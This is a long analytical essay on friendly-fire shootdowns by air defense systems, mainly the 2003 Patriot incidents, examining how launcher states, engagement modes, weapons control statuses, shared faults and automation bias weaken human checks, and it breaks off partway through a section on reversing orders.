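A crew works under several settings at once, so the effect of changing one can depend on the others. This had fatal results during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot units shot down two allied jets within two weeks. In the second case, an officer gave an order meant only to prepare for a launch, but the order triggered one.

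### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight at them. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no response. The crew fired in self-defense and killed both people in the Tornado, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

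The RAF's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement. Several earlier decisions and faults had misled them. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's descent fitted those criteria. The jet's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic.

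The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human factors work, gives less than 10 seconds. By Bertuccelli's estimates, a minute is enough for even a slow verification. In 10 seconds, the crew could have done little more than accept the label on the screen.

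It is also unclear whether Patriot needed anyone's approval to fire. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the system was in a semi-autonomous mode and that the operator authorized the shot. Bertuccelli noted in 2004 that people believed the shootdowns happened in automatic mode. The British board's statement that the crew launched the missile fits Scharre's version better. If he is right, the opt-in check was in place and failed.

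### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. The computer could still work quickly, but nothing could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier, when a Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

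Hawley says there was no ballistic missile, only a false track caused by radar interference. The interceptor had its own seeker for the last part of its flight. Finding no missile, it probably locked on to one of the jets, and it killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command's account differs. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command center had mistaken the jet itself for a missile. The Post also reports that the center ordered the launch. But a passage of the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says only that the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that two interceptors then launched, which fits Hawley's version.

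The two explanations of the track may also be compatible. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic missile tracks. White's jet may therefore have helped create the track that led to his death.

One opt-out check remained after the launch, because someone could still have aborted the engagement. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting it. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command announced that it would punish no one. White's father told reporters that the interceptors had destroyed the jet less than 10 seconds after his son saw them launch. If so, the tactical director had only seconds to doubt a track that two batteries had reported.

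### How rare the mistakes were

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot fire units, each a battery with its own radar and launchers. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board judged that eight of those engagements succeeded and that the ninth probably did.

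Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were therefore against friendly jets. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements because he includes one in which an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. Patriot did not fire in that incident, so 18 percent is a better measure of how often it fired at friendly jets.

The risk looks much smaller for pilots, at one loss for every 20,500 sorties. Both figures are correct, but they measure different risks, so a crew about to fire had good reason to hesitate even though a pilot taking off could reasonably feel safe from Patriot.

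The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic," a design suited to heavy missile attacks. Nine missiles in 30 days was not a heavy attack, unless several arrived together. The crews were accepting the risks of automatic fire when they seldom needed its speed. The board recommended giving operators more control.

### What "ready" means in each mode

The standby arrangement was a reasonable idea. It added an opt-in check to automatic mode within days, without any change to the software. Its weakness was that the same action now served both to prepare a launcher and to permit it to fire:

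| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | No launch until someone readies a launcher and approves the shot | No launch until someone approves the shot |
| **Automatic mode** | No launch until someone readies a launcher | Launch unless someone stops it |

Readying the launchers removes the last opt-in check in automatic mode, but in semi-automatic mode the operator must still approve the launch. The tactical director's order to ready the launchers would have been harmless if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode.

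The order of the changes also matters, because whoever makes the second change removes the last check, even if someone else made the first. If a crew switches to automatic while the launchers are on standby, nothing fires, and the change may seem safe. It becomes dangerous only when someone readies the launchers, perhaps hours later and at another post. If the launchers are readied first, switching to automatic is the dangerous step.

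If a track is already waiting when the second change takes effect, the system can fire at once. On 2 April the tactical director readied the launchers because of a track, so the check disappeared when there was already a track to fire at. A separate "permit fire" control would have let him prepare the launchers without releasing them, but it would have required one more action during a real attack.

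### Thirty-six combinations

Three weapons control statuses, three warning levels, two engagement modes and two launcher states give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Commanders can also hold or delegate engagement authority, which doubles the total to 72. Five yes-or-no rules of engagement multiply that by 32, to 2,304 combinations, more than any crew could rehearse.

Most of the differences between the combinations don't affect whether a person has to approve a particular shot. A warning level gives no permission to fire, so the original 36 combinations reduce to 12. If the software applies the weapons control status correctly and an unknown track appears that does not threaten the unit, the system will fire without further approval in only one of the 12: weapons free, automatic mode and ready launchers.

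There are 20 ways to loosen one of these three settings by a single step. Only three of them bring all three settings to their loosest: changing from tight to free, switching to automatic, or readying the launchers, in each case when the other two are already there. Weapons tight also allows firing at a track labeled hostile, so the system fires at such a track without approval in two of the 12 combinations, and five of the 20 steps lead to that result.

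Before changing a setting, a crew therefore needs to ask whether the change would produce one of the few combinations in which the system fires by itself. The crew doesn't have to memorize every combination, but it does have to know all the other current settings, including any that someone changed at another post.

The settings also affect different features of what Perrow called tight coupling:

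| Change | Effect on coupling |
|---|---|
| Raise the warning level | No direct effect, though commanders may respond by changing other settings |
| Change from tight to free | Removes a step, the search for evidence that the track is hostile |
| Require a radio warning before firing | Adds a step and a pause |
| Delegate engagement authority to the crew | Removes the wait for a second person |
| Switch to automatic mode | Lets the process continue without waiting for anyone |
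| Ready the launchers | Removes a delay, but makes more interceptors available |

Readying the launchers removes spare time before firing, but it also gives the battery more interceptors to use if some miss. A commander who keeps most launchers on standby to prevent a mistake may have too few ready when several missiles arrive together.

The standby arrangement loosened the coupling but made the system more complex, because the effect of an order given at the battalion now depended on a mode set at the batteries. Perrow had doubts about improvised buffers. Patriot's commanders did add one, but it interacted with automatic mode in a way the tactical director did not expect.

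Scharre treats both shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. Ding accepts that this partly fits the F/A-18 but argues that much of the rest was preventable. Testers had known that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet nobody had fixed the problem or included it in operators' training. Ding's argument is stronger for the Tornado, because Perrow did not count accidents that followed ignored warnings as normal accidents.

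### Why counting checks is not enough

Suppose an operator misses 10 percent of wrong identifications, and a second operator with different information also misses 10 percent. Only 1 percent get past both. But if both operators rely on one faulty display, the second will miss almost everything that the first missed, and nearly 10 percent can get through. In general,

errors that pass both = errors the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

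The share in that formula is 10 percent if the checks are independent and close to 100 percent if they have the same blind spot. Most real cases fall in between.

To see how quickly a shared fault matters, let *s* be the share of errors that it hides from everyone. If each operator still misses 10 percent overall, the share that passes two of them is *s* + (0.1 − *s*)² / (1 − *s*). The table also shows what happens with a third operator of the same kind:

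| Errors hidden from everyone | Pass two operators | Pass three operators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 2 percent | 2.7 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 5 percent | 5.3 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 9 percent | 9.0 percent | 9.0 percent |

If a shared fault hides 5 percent of errors from everyone at the same display, adding a third operator there hardly helps. An outside checker who has separate information but misses half of all errors would cut the share of errors that get through from 5.3 percent to about 2.6 percent. A mediocre check that uses separate information can therefore catch more of the remaining errors than a very good check that uses the same display.

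These differences become important when there are many chances to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003. If there were 2 million observations and the software mislabeled one in 10,000, an invented rate used here for illustration, crews would have faced 200 false labels. Two independent checks would let through two of them, while two checks that tend to miss the same errors could let through nearly 20. A small weakness in the checks could therefore matter in a war with so few enemy targets.

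A single fault in the Tornado's IFF weakened all three checks that failed in the shootdown: the automated identification, the IFF and the human operator. According to the British findings, a missing IFF reply was one of the criteria the software used to identify a missile, and a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the classification. The operator then relied on the software's label and on the same missing reply. These findings contradict Scharre's description of the shootdown as a failure of three "separate, independent systems".

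The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely. But if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, Mode 1 would presumably have failed too. A connection to headquarters would have been a more independent check, because staff there might have recognized the flight from other information.

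More people were involved in the F/A-18 case, which seems to have made matters worse. Central Command's investigators found that the matching reports made operators at the two batteries and the command center "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. That confidence would have been sensible if the reports were independent, but the second report added almost nothing if interference between neighboring radars had caused both. The operators needed to ask whether a false track at one battery would also have appeared at the other.

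A similar problem may have affected the Vincennes in 1988. Ding describes evidence that the ship's computer automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for an update under the old number would have received data on the wrong aircraft. This could explain why several people reported that the airliner was descending, although they may instead have misread its decreasing range as altitude.

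Sometimes a warning came from outside the crew. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes a reporter who was embedded with American forces in 2003. The reporter was in a command post where operators were staring at their screens when a technician from Patriot's manufacturer ran in shouting, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The reporter said the system had been showing false missile tracks and had identified friendly aircraft as missiles. This is only an anecdote, but the technician apparently knew something the operators could not see on their displays.

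### Do looser settings remove human judgment?

A step toward looser settings may or may not remove a human check, depending on the settings already in force. The order of 2 April did, because readying the launchers removed the last approval before firing. Delegating engagement authority can also remove a person from the decision. But only a few of the 20 single steps lead to automatic fire, and a higher warning level removes no check by itself. A change in the rules can even add a check, such as a radio warning.

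Human approval can still fail to prevent a mistaken shot. Task & Purpose reported that in 2024 the crew of the Gettysburg mistook two returning Navy jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and people approved the shots.

A second view is that looser settings move judgment earlier, to the people who write the software, rules and orders. CNA (2018), a research organization that studies military operations, argues that this can be an improvement. It found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, even though people made the final decisions. From 2009, international forces there did more of the work before an operation, such as studying normal civilian life in the area. CNA's analysis suggests that such measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions.

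This is good evidence for careful preparation but weaker evidence for automatic fire. The planners in Afghanistan used recent information about a particular place, and soldiers could still decide not to shoot. The people who set Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles did so early and covered weapons from around the world, so the criteria were too general for a war in which almost every aircraft was friendly.

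Early decisions can also limit what operators notice later. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, argued for a display that showed how quickly an aircraft's altitude was changing. Ding reports that Jaffe lost the argument. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the Vincennes crew had to do this in combat.

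On 2 April 2003, nobody seems to have judged the track in time. Those who selected automatic mode had decided in advance that Patriot should fire at ballistic missiles, and they relied on the standby arrangement for a second check. The tactical director apparently expected to make a decision after the launchers were ready. When one person hands a judgment to another, both need to know who is responsible for it, but here each side could suppose that the decision about this track would be made at another time.

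A third view is that the human checks were already nominal, so the settings made little difference. Hawley reports that the Army's investigators criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question" and training that emphasized "rote drills" over judgment. Scharre adds that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. If operators approve every recommendation, an opt-in check protects friendly aircraft only when the operator is absent or slow.

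The two mistaken shootdowns alone don't show how often the checks failed, because they leave out the false tracks that crews declined to fire at. With perhaps millions of observations and only two shootdowns, something was filtering out most mistakes, but it may have been the software rather than the crews.

People also served as a check between engagements. Scharre points out that operators could halt the system once they saw that something was wrong, and he thinks this prevented many more shootdowns. Commanders changed the settings within days of the Tornado shootdown. Their remedy was flawed, but an automatic system that nobody could stop might have repeated the same error until it ran out of missiles.

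### Experiments on people and automated advice

Experiments can measure how often people reject a machine's bad advice, which can't be measured from the shootdowns. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is reliable enough to trust.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether the aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practiced on five pictures and then identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct and whether its source had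 "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Half of the advice was wrong, so it should have contradicted about half of their first answers. If participants switched only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in nearly half of those cases.

Horowitz and Kahn estimated that, holding other factors constant, people with the least background in AI switched to its advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore increase reliance on AI before greater knowledge reduces it. The study did not follow people as they learned, so it does not show that a short course would increase reliance.

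In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time, against 23 percent for the public.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. In a breakdown by type of advice, which gives lower rates overall, the cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it had not. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

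Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that military education may help people trust machines appropriately. The cadets' skill at the task could also explain it. They got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to accept advice. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

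These results give a rough estimate of how many wrong recommendations the cadets would miss. If 77 percent of their first answers were right, and they switched to the recommended answer in 28 percent of disagreements, they would miss about 45 percent. With the lower switching rates in the breakdown, they would miss about a third. The public would miss between 60 and 72 percent. Human checks would help considerably, but they would miss far more than the 10 percent in the earlier example. Even two independent cadets who each missed 45 percent would let through about 20 percent of wrong recommendations.

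Trained Patriot operators could do better or worse than this. The cadets were volunteers earning a tiny amount of course credit, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They also answered before they saw any advice, whereas a Patriot operator usually sees the computer's label first. Forming an opinion first probably makes it easier to disagree with the computer, so the experiments may underestimate automation bias. A Patriot display could also ask operators to identify some tracks before showing them the label, but only when there is time.

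The cadets' trust in well-tested advice would also protect them only if they were told the truth about the testing. By 2003, testers had found that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training left this out. A careful operator who believed the Army's assurances would have trusted the system too much.

Reliable performance can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Patriot's success against ballistic missiles gave crews a sound reason to trust it against those missiles, but little evidence that it could tell a missile from a jet.

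Distrusting the computer can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, because its crew rejected correct data from Aegis. The crew needed a reason to doubt their own conclusion, so telling them to doubt the computer more would not have helped.

None of these experiments reproduces the long wait before an attack. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley to study the shootdowns, described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators in the experiments knew that a decision was coming every few seconds, but an operator in automatic mode may have to notice a single bad engagement after a day in which nothing happened.

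The Army tried to give Patriot crews better support after 2003. In a 2006 test of new software, it added a fire coordination center to the battalion command post, with more people and a wider picture of the air battle. Hawley reports that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. He had warned that the crews were poorly trained for it, so the result does not show whether the larger team would have worked with better preparation.

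## Who knows which setting is in force

Adding people to a command post helps only if they know which settings the batteries are using, and the officer who readied the launchers on 2 April 2003 apparently did not. Pilots, allied crews and airlines also act on what they believe the settings are. A pilot with a broken transponder may fly home over a line of batteries, believing they are all on weapons tight, when one never received the order and is still on weapons free.

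### What a Patriot crew can see

The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) describes a status panel above and between the two operators in a battery's control shelter. Its colored lamps and readouts cover most of the settings, but the manual's list of them includes none for the engagement mode:

| Setting | Where the crew finds it |
|---|---|
| Weapons control status | Panel: hold, tight or free |
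| Air defense warning | Panel: white, yellow or red |
| Launcher state | Panel: operate or standby, for each launcher |
| Method of control | Panel: centralized, decentralized or autonomous |
| Engagement mode | A push button on the operator's console |
| Rules of engagement | Written orders |

An operator can presumably check the mode at the console. But a battery commander who enters the shelter during an alert and reads the panel could see that the battery is on weapons tight with its launchers ready, and still not know whether it will wait for approval before firing. The Army has modernized the consoles since 1997, so today's crews may have a clearer display.

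The terms are also easy to confuse. "Autonomous" on the panel means that the battery has no communications with higher authority, so a battery can be autonomous and in semi-automatic mode at once. "Hold" appears in three controls. One is weapons hold, another is "engage hold", which prevents automatic launches at one target, and the third is "hold fire", which stops the engagement of one target and destroys any missile already flying toward it. "Cease fire" leaves that missile in flight. An operator who realizes after launch that the target is friendly therefore has to choose "hold fire", although "cease fire" sounds at least as final.

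Even a careful reader can misread the labels. According to the manual, a readout marked DEFCON shows the state of emission control, meaning the limits on using radars and radios, but Bertuccelli labeled it "Defense Condition" in his study of the system. He also criticized the operators' display for clutter and a lack of immediate feedback.

### Mode confusion

Aviation researchers encountered this problem when airliners got flight computers with many modes. In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how pilots lose track of what the automation is doing. They described mode errors, in which a person acts correctly for one mode while the system is in another. A probable example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 people. The pilots seem to have entered "33" intending a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet per minute. The autopilot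 was in a different mode, so the plane descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain.

Sarter and Woods noticed that automation changes the typical error. People who mistake the mode of a simple device take a wrong action, but when a system acts by itself, they more often fail to step in because they don't realize it is about to do something they don't want. An opt-out check in air defense depends on people noticing what the system is about to do.

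Nancy Leveson, a software safety engineer, and her colleagues later listed six design features that tend to cause mode confusion. All six have plausible counterparts in air defense:

| Design feature | Example in air defense |
|---|---|
| A display or control means different things in different modes | A ready launcher waits for approval in semi-automatic mode but can fire without it in automatic mode |
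| The system behaves inconsistently | On weapons tight, a crew may not fire at an unidentified jet but may usually fire at an unidentified missile heading for it |
| The mode changes without a command from the operator | An aircraft crosses into a weapons free zone, and a different status now applies to it |
| The system limits what the operator can do | An operator approves a shot, but the launcher is on standby |
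| An action has unintended side effects | Relabeling a track as a missile also puts it under a more permissive status |
| Feedback is missing | Nothing at the battalion shows that a battery has switched to automatic |

Patriot has only two engagement modes, far fewer than a modern airliner, so crews have less to learn. But a crew may find it harder to notice that the system is in the wrong mode. An airliner in the wrong mode soon starts to climb, turn or descend in a way that an attentive pilot can notice. A Patriot battery in automatic mode with no target to engage behaves just as it would in semi-automatic mode, so the crew could be wrong about the mode for days and might not find out until the battery launches a missile.

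### How a setting reaches the force

A change in status starts with the area air defense commander and passes down through several headquarters by data link or voice. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a manual chapter, describes three circuits that generally connect a brigade with a Patriot battalion during an air battle. One carries data automatically, the second is for the two tactical directors to discuss identification, and the third is for their assistants to discuss engagements. High-frequency radio backs up both voice circuits. A director and an assistant sitting side by side may therefore hear different parts of the same event, and each has to pass on what the other needs.

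The batteries can exchange data only in Patriot's own data language, so the battalion has to translate data from the rest of the force for them. A battery that loses its link to the battalion also loses that translation. A panel at the battalion displays the status of all its batteries. If that panel omitted the engagement mode, as the battery's panel seems to have done, the tactical director could know that every launcher was on standby without knowing what would happen when he readied them.

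An order can fail at several points after someone sends it. Patriot's communications equipment validates incoming messages, which shows that the data arrived intact but not that anyone read it. Operators have an "acknowledge" button, which erases an alert and silences its alarm. A busy operator might press it mainly to stop the noise, and whoever takes over the console an hour later would find no alert. The receiver of a voice order can repeat it back, which catches a misheard word. None of these steps shows that the crew has carried out the order.

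The panel handles alert state better. The readout is yellow while the battery is working toward the ordered state and green once the battery has reached it. If a headquarters could see the same distinction for weapons control status and engagement mode, it would know which batteries had received a change and which had applied it.

Small failure rates matter because a force has many units. With about 60 Patriot fire units, as in Iraq in 2003, and a 99 percent chance that each one receives and applies a change correctly, the chance that all 60 do so is about 55 percent if failures are independent. At 99.9 percent, it rises to about 94 percent. Delay also leaves some units working under the old status. If an order passes by voice through four headquarters and each takes 30 seconds, those units receive it two minutes late, and a jet flying at 250 meters per second covers 30 kilometers in that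 time.

### When communications fail

A Patriot battery can lose contact with its battalion in stages. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual lists three methods of control that an operator can select: decentralized control with a data link to the battalion, independent operation with only voice contact, and autonomous operation with no contact at all. A battery with only voice contact can still receive a new weapons control status but no longer gets the battalion's tracks automatically, while an autonomous battery receives neither.

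Under the Army's normal rule, a unit that has lost all contact keeps its current settings, apart from scheduled changes. Everyone else can then work out what the unit is doing, provided they know what it last heard. But its settings don't adapt as the situation changes, and it may have lost contact just before an order to stop firing at unknown tracks.

Even with the status frozen, losing contact can also change when a crew may fire and who decides. If a sector commander was approving each shot, the crew can no longer ask for approval. Unless its orders delegate that authority in advance, it can fire only in self-defense, so it is more restricted even though the lamp still shows "tight". If its orders do delegate the authority, the break removes a human check and nobody at headquarters sees it happen. This seems to be the danger behind the manual's warning that Patriot units falling back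 on procedures instead of direct control "must not make bad situations worse by causing fratricide."

An article from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, proposes a stricter default, under which autonomous systems would lose permissions immediately when the evidence supporting those permissions degrades. A battery under such a rule might drop from free to tight as soon as its link fails. Friendly pilots would be safer, but an enemy could restrict the battery's fire by jamming its radios, perhaps minutes before an attack. Iran had a rule of this stricter kind in 2020, and it failed because the operator who shot down Flight 752 broke it.

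The better default depends on the battery's location and the threat it faces. Freezing a permissive status makes sense for a battery that faces ballistic missiles, which few friendly aircraft resemble. The stricter default is easier to justify for a battery beneath the return route of friendly jets, because a crew that loses contact also loses information that would help it recognize them.

### The Black Hawks, 1994

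The problem so far has been units that don't know the official setting. A unit can also know the written rule but no longer follow it, while other units assume it still does.

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone set up after the 1991 Gulf War, and the helicopters were carrying officials who worked with the Kurdish population there. A radar plane was overhead to control both the fighters and the helicopters.

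Under the written rules, no aircraft was to enter the zone until fighters had searched it. The Army's helicopters had long been going in earlier, and their crews had come to treat the rule as not applying to them. The rules also assigned different IFF codes inside and outside the zone, but the crews used the outside code throughout. They also stayed on the outside radio frequency, where the fighter pilots couldn't hear them.

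The F-15 pilots thought they were the first aircraft into the zone that morning. They found two slow contacts on radar, and an IFF query got no answer in the code the pilots expected. An encrypted query got no lasting friendly reply either, and investigators never settled why. When the lead pilot reported the contacts, the controllers on the radar plane did not tell him that Black Hawks were in the area, although they had tracked them earlier. He flew past to identify the aircraft and called them Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-made helicopter. His wingman answered that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds. The pilots fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

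In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an Army officer who had been wounded by friendly fire earlier in his career, attributes this to what he calls practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure." In his account, planners write rules for a tightly coupled emergency, in which every unit has to fit in with every other. Daily operations are loosely coupled, so the full set of rules feels clumsy, and each unit sensibly adapts them to its own work. Nothing bad happens for a long time because the units seldom depend on one another. Then some event suddenly makes the organization tightly coupled again, and each unit acts as if the others were still following the original rules.

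Perrow treated coupling mainly as a lasting property of a system. In Snook's account, however, an organization that had been loosely coupled for about three years became tightly coupled within minutes, with the same aircraft, radios and people. The change happened when two groups of aircraft met over a valley. No commander chose it, so there was no message that people could record and question, as there is when a commander orders a change from weapons tight to free.

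Practical drift is easier to recognize after an accident than before one, because most organizations depart from their written procedures somewhere and most of those departures never kill anyone. It explains well why an experienced pilot's mistake went uncorrected when he took a Black Hawk for a Hind at close range. The search rule, the code and the shared frequency could each have corrected it if all the units had been using them in the same way. Practical drift doesn't explain why he made the mistake.

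In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey treat the same case as a lack of adequate control over safety at each level of the organization. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies. Snook's suggests regularly checking what units actually do. A control engineer would add that headquarters needs a way to learn about local exceptions and must then forbid them or tell everyone else. For air defense, that means recording the settings a crew actually uses, including any habit of leaving launchers ready or the system in automatic mode overnight.

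### Allies and airlines

Allies have more difficulty knowing which setting is in force, because their settings come from different governments. The Army's 1997 manual warned that the chance that all the forces in a joint operation had trained together was "remote", and that allies would probably have incompatible equipment and might not share a language.

At 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says Kuwaiti air defenses shot them down by mistake. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

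That statement did not specify whether the weapon came from the ground or from another aircraft, as Air Data News pointed out. Within days, the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets. TWZ could not independently confirm the story (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, 2026). Its summary links the shootdown to the drone raid that killed six Americans, but those soldiers had died about 21 hours earlier. The F/A-18 account is the best available explanation, but it remains unofficial.

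More than nine months later, no findings from the investigation are public. Neither government has said which weapon fired, what weapons control status the Kuwaitis were using, who held engagement authority, or whether anyone had told the American crews. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), the most important unanswered question is why the pilot did not identify the F-15Es before firing, since both aircraft types carry IFF.

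The missing weapons control status would show where to look for the failure. Under weapons tight, someone must have wrongly concluded that the jets were hostile. Under weapons free, the pilot could fire without deciding they were hostile, so the question is why nothing marked them as friendly or kept them out of the area. Under weapons hold, the pilot must have fired in self-defense, on a higher commander's order or in breach of the rules. Better identification training would help under weapons tight, but it might do little under weapons free if American and Kuwaiti IFF codes did not match.

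The public knows even less about the American F-16 lost on 4 December 2026. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an unnamed official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet. Frank (2026) reports in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* that military officials have not identified the other American aircraft or explained how it came to target the F-16.

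Airlines usually learn nothing about weapons control statuses. They see only whether an airspace is open and what warnings governments have issued. Tehran's airspace was open on the morning of Flight 752. Partial restrictions can also mislead airlines, because a height limit suggests that someone has judged the air above it to be safe. In July 2014, Ukraine closed the airspace over its eastern war zone up to 32,000 feet, though missiles in the area could reach much higher. Three days later, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 at 33,000 feet, killing 298 people.

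Armed forces have good reason to keep statuses secret, since an enemy who knew that a battery was on hold could choose that moment to attack. But airlines only need to know where not to fly, and a government can close an airspace without revealing which setting made it dangerous. Even a published status would give limited reassurance, because all weapon control procedures include the right of self-defense, as the U.S. Air Force notes.

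An opponent's satellites can photograph launchers moving into position, and its electronic sensors can detect a radar that starts transmitting. But a change from tight to free, or from semi-automatic to automatic, takes only an order or the press of a button, and the launcher and radar may look the same afterward. The opponent therefore has to infer the setting from how the battery behaves, and the clearest evidence comes when it fires. This limits what a government can achieve by choosing a stricter setting in a crisis. If it returns its batteries to semi-automatic mode to lower the risk of an accident, the other side has little way to verify the change and may keep planning for automatic fire.

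## Returning to a stricter setting

When a commander returns a battery from free to tight, or from automatic to semi-automatic mode, the change governs only what the battery does next. Stopping an engagement that has already begun takes a separate order, and stopping a missile in flight takes a command to the missile or its guidance. Each has its own deadline:

| What someone wants to reverse | How | Deadline |
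|---|---|---|
| The setting | A new status, mode or set of rules | Before the next mistaken engagement begins |
| An engagement under way | An order to stop firing at one target | Before the next launch |
| A missile in flight | A command that destroys it or spoils its guidance | Before it reaches the target |

If a headquarters orders weapons tight ten seconds after a battery fires at a friendly jet, the order may protect the next jet that appears as an unknown track, but it does not stop the missile already in flight.

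### Orders to stop firing

Commanders control individual engagements with fire control orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define three primary ones:

- "Engage" directs or authorizes a unit to fire at a designated target.
- "Cease engagement" or "cease fire" stops the firing sequence against a designated target. The crew may keep tracking it, and missiles already in flight may continue to intercept.
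- "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing. If it is technically possible, the crew must also prevent missiles in flight from intercepting.

The Joint Chiefs treat "cease engagement" and "cease fire" as the same order, but *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, an Army standard for displays, has a separate symbol for each and another for "hold fire." A symbol attached to a track has an advantage over a spoken order because everyone watching that display can see which target the order applies to.

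Ordering hold fire can kill people if the missile it destroys is chasing a real attacker. Suppose an attacker that escaped this missile would kill nine people on average, allowing for the chance that another defense stops it, and a friendly jet carries two people. Counting only deaths, and assuming the missile would otherwise hit and kill, hold fire is better only if the target is more than about 82 percent likely to be friendly. Hearing the pilot on the radio could easily make a crew that certain, but a vague unease about the track could not. When the crew is merely unsure, cease fire at least prevents a second launch.

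Some missiles, such as the Stinger, also guide themselves and cannot be commanded after launch. Others need support from a radar on the ground or on a ship, and losing that support can keep them from reaching the target, which is what a hold fire order is meant to do. According to Business Insider, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone in February 2024, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

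### How long a reversal takes

A person can prevent the next mistaken shot only if

time to notice + decide + transmit + receive + act < time to the next shot.

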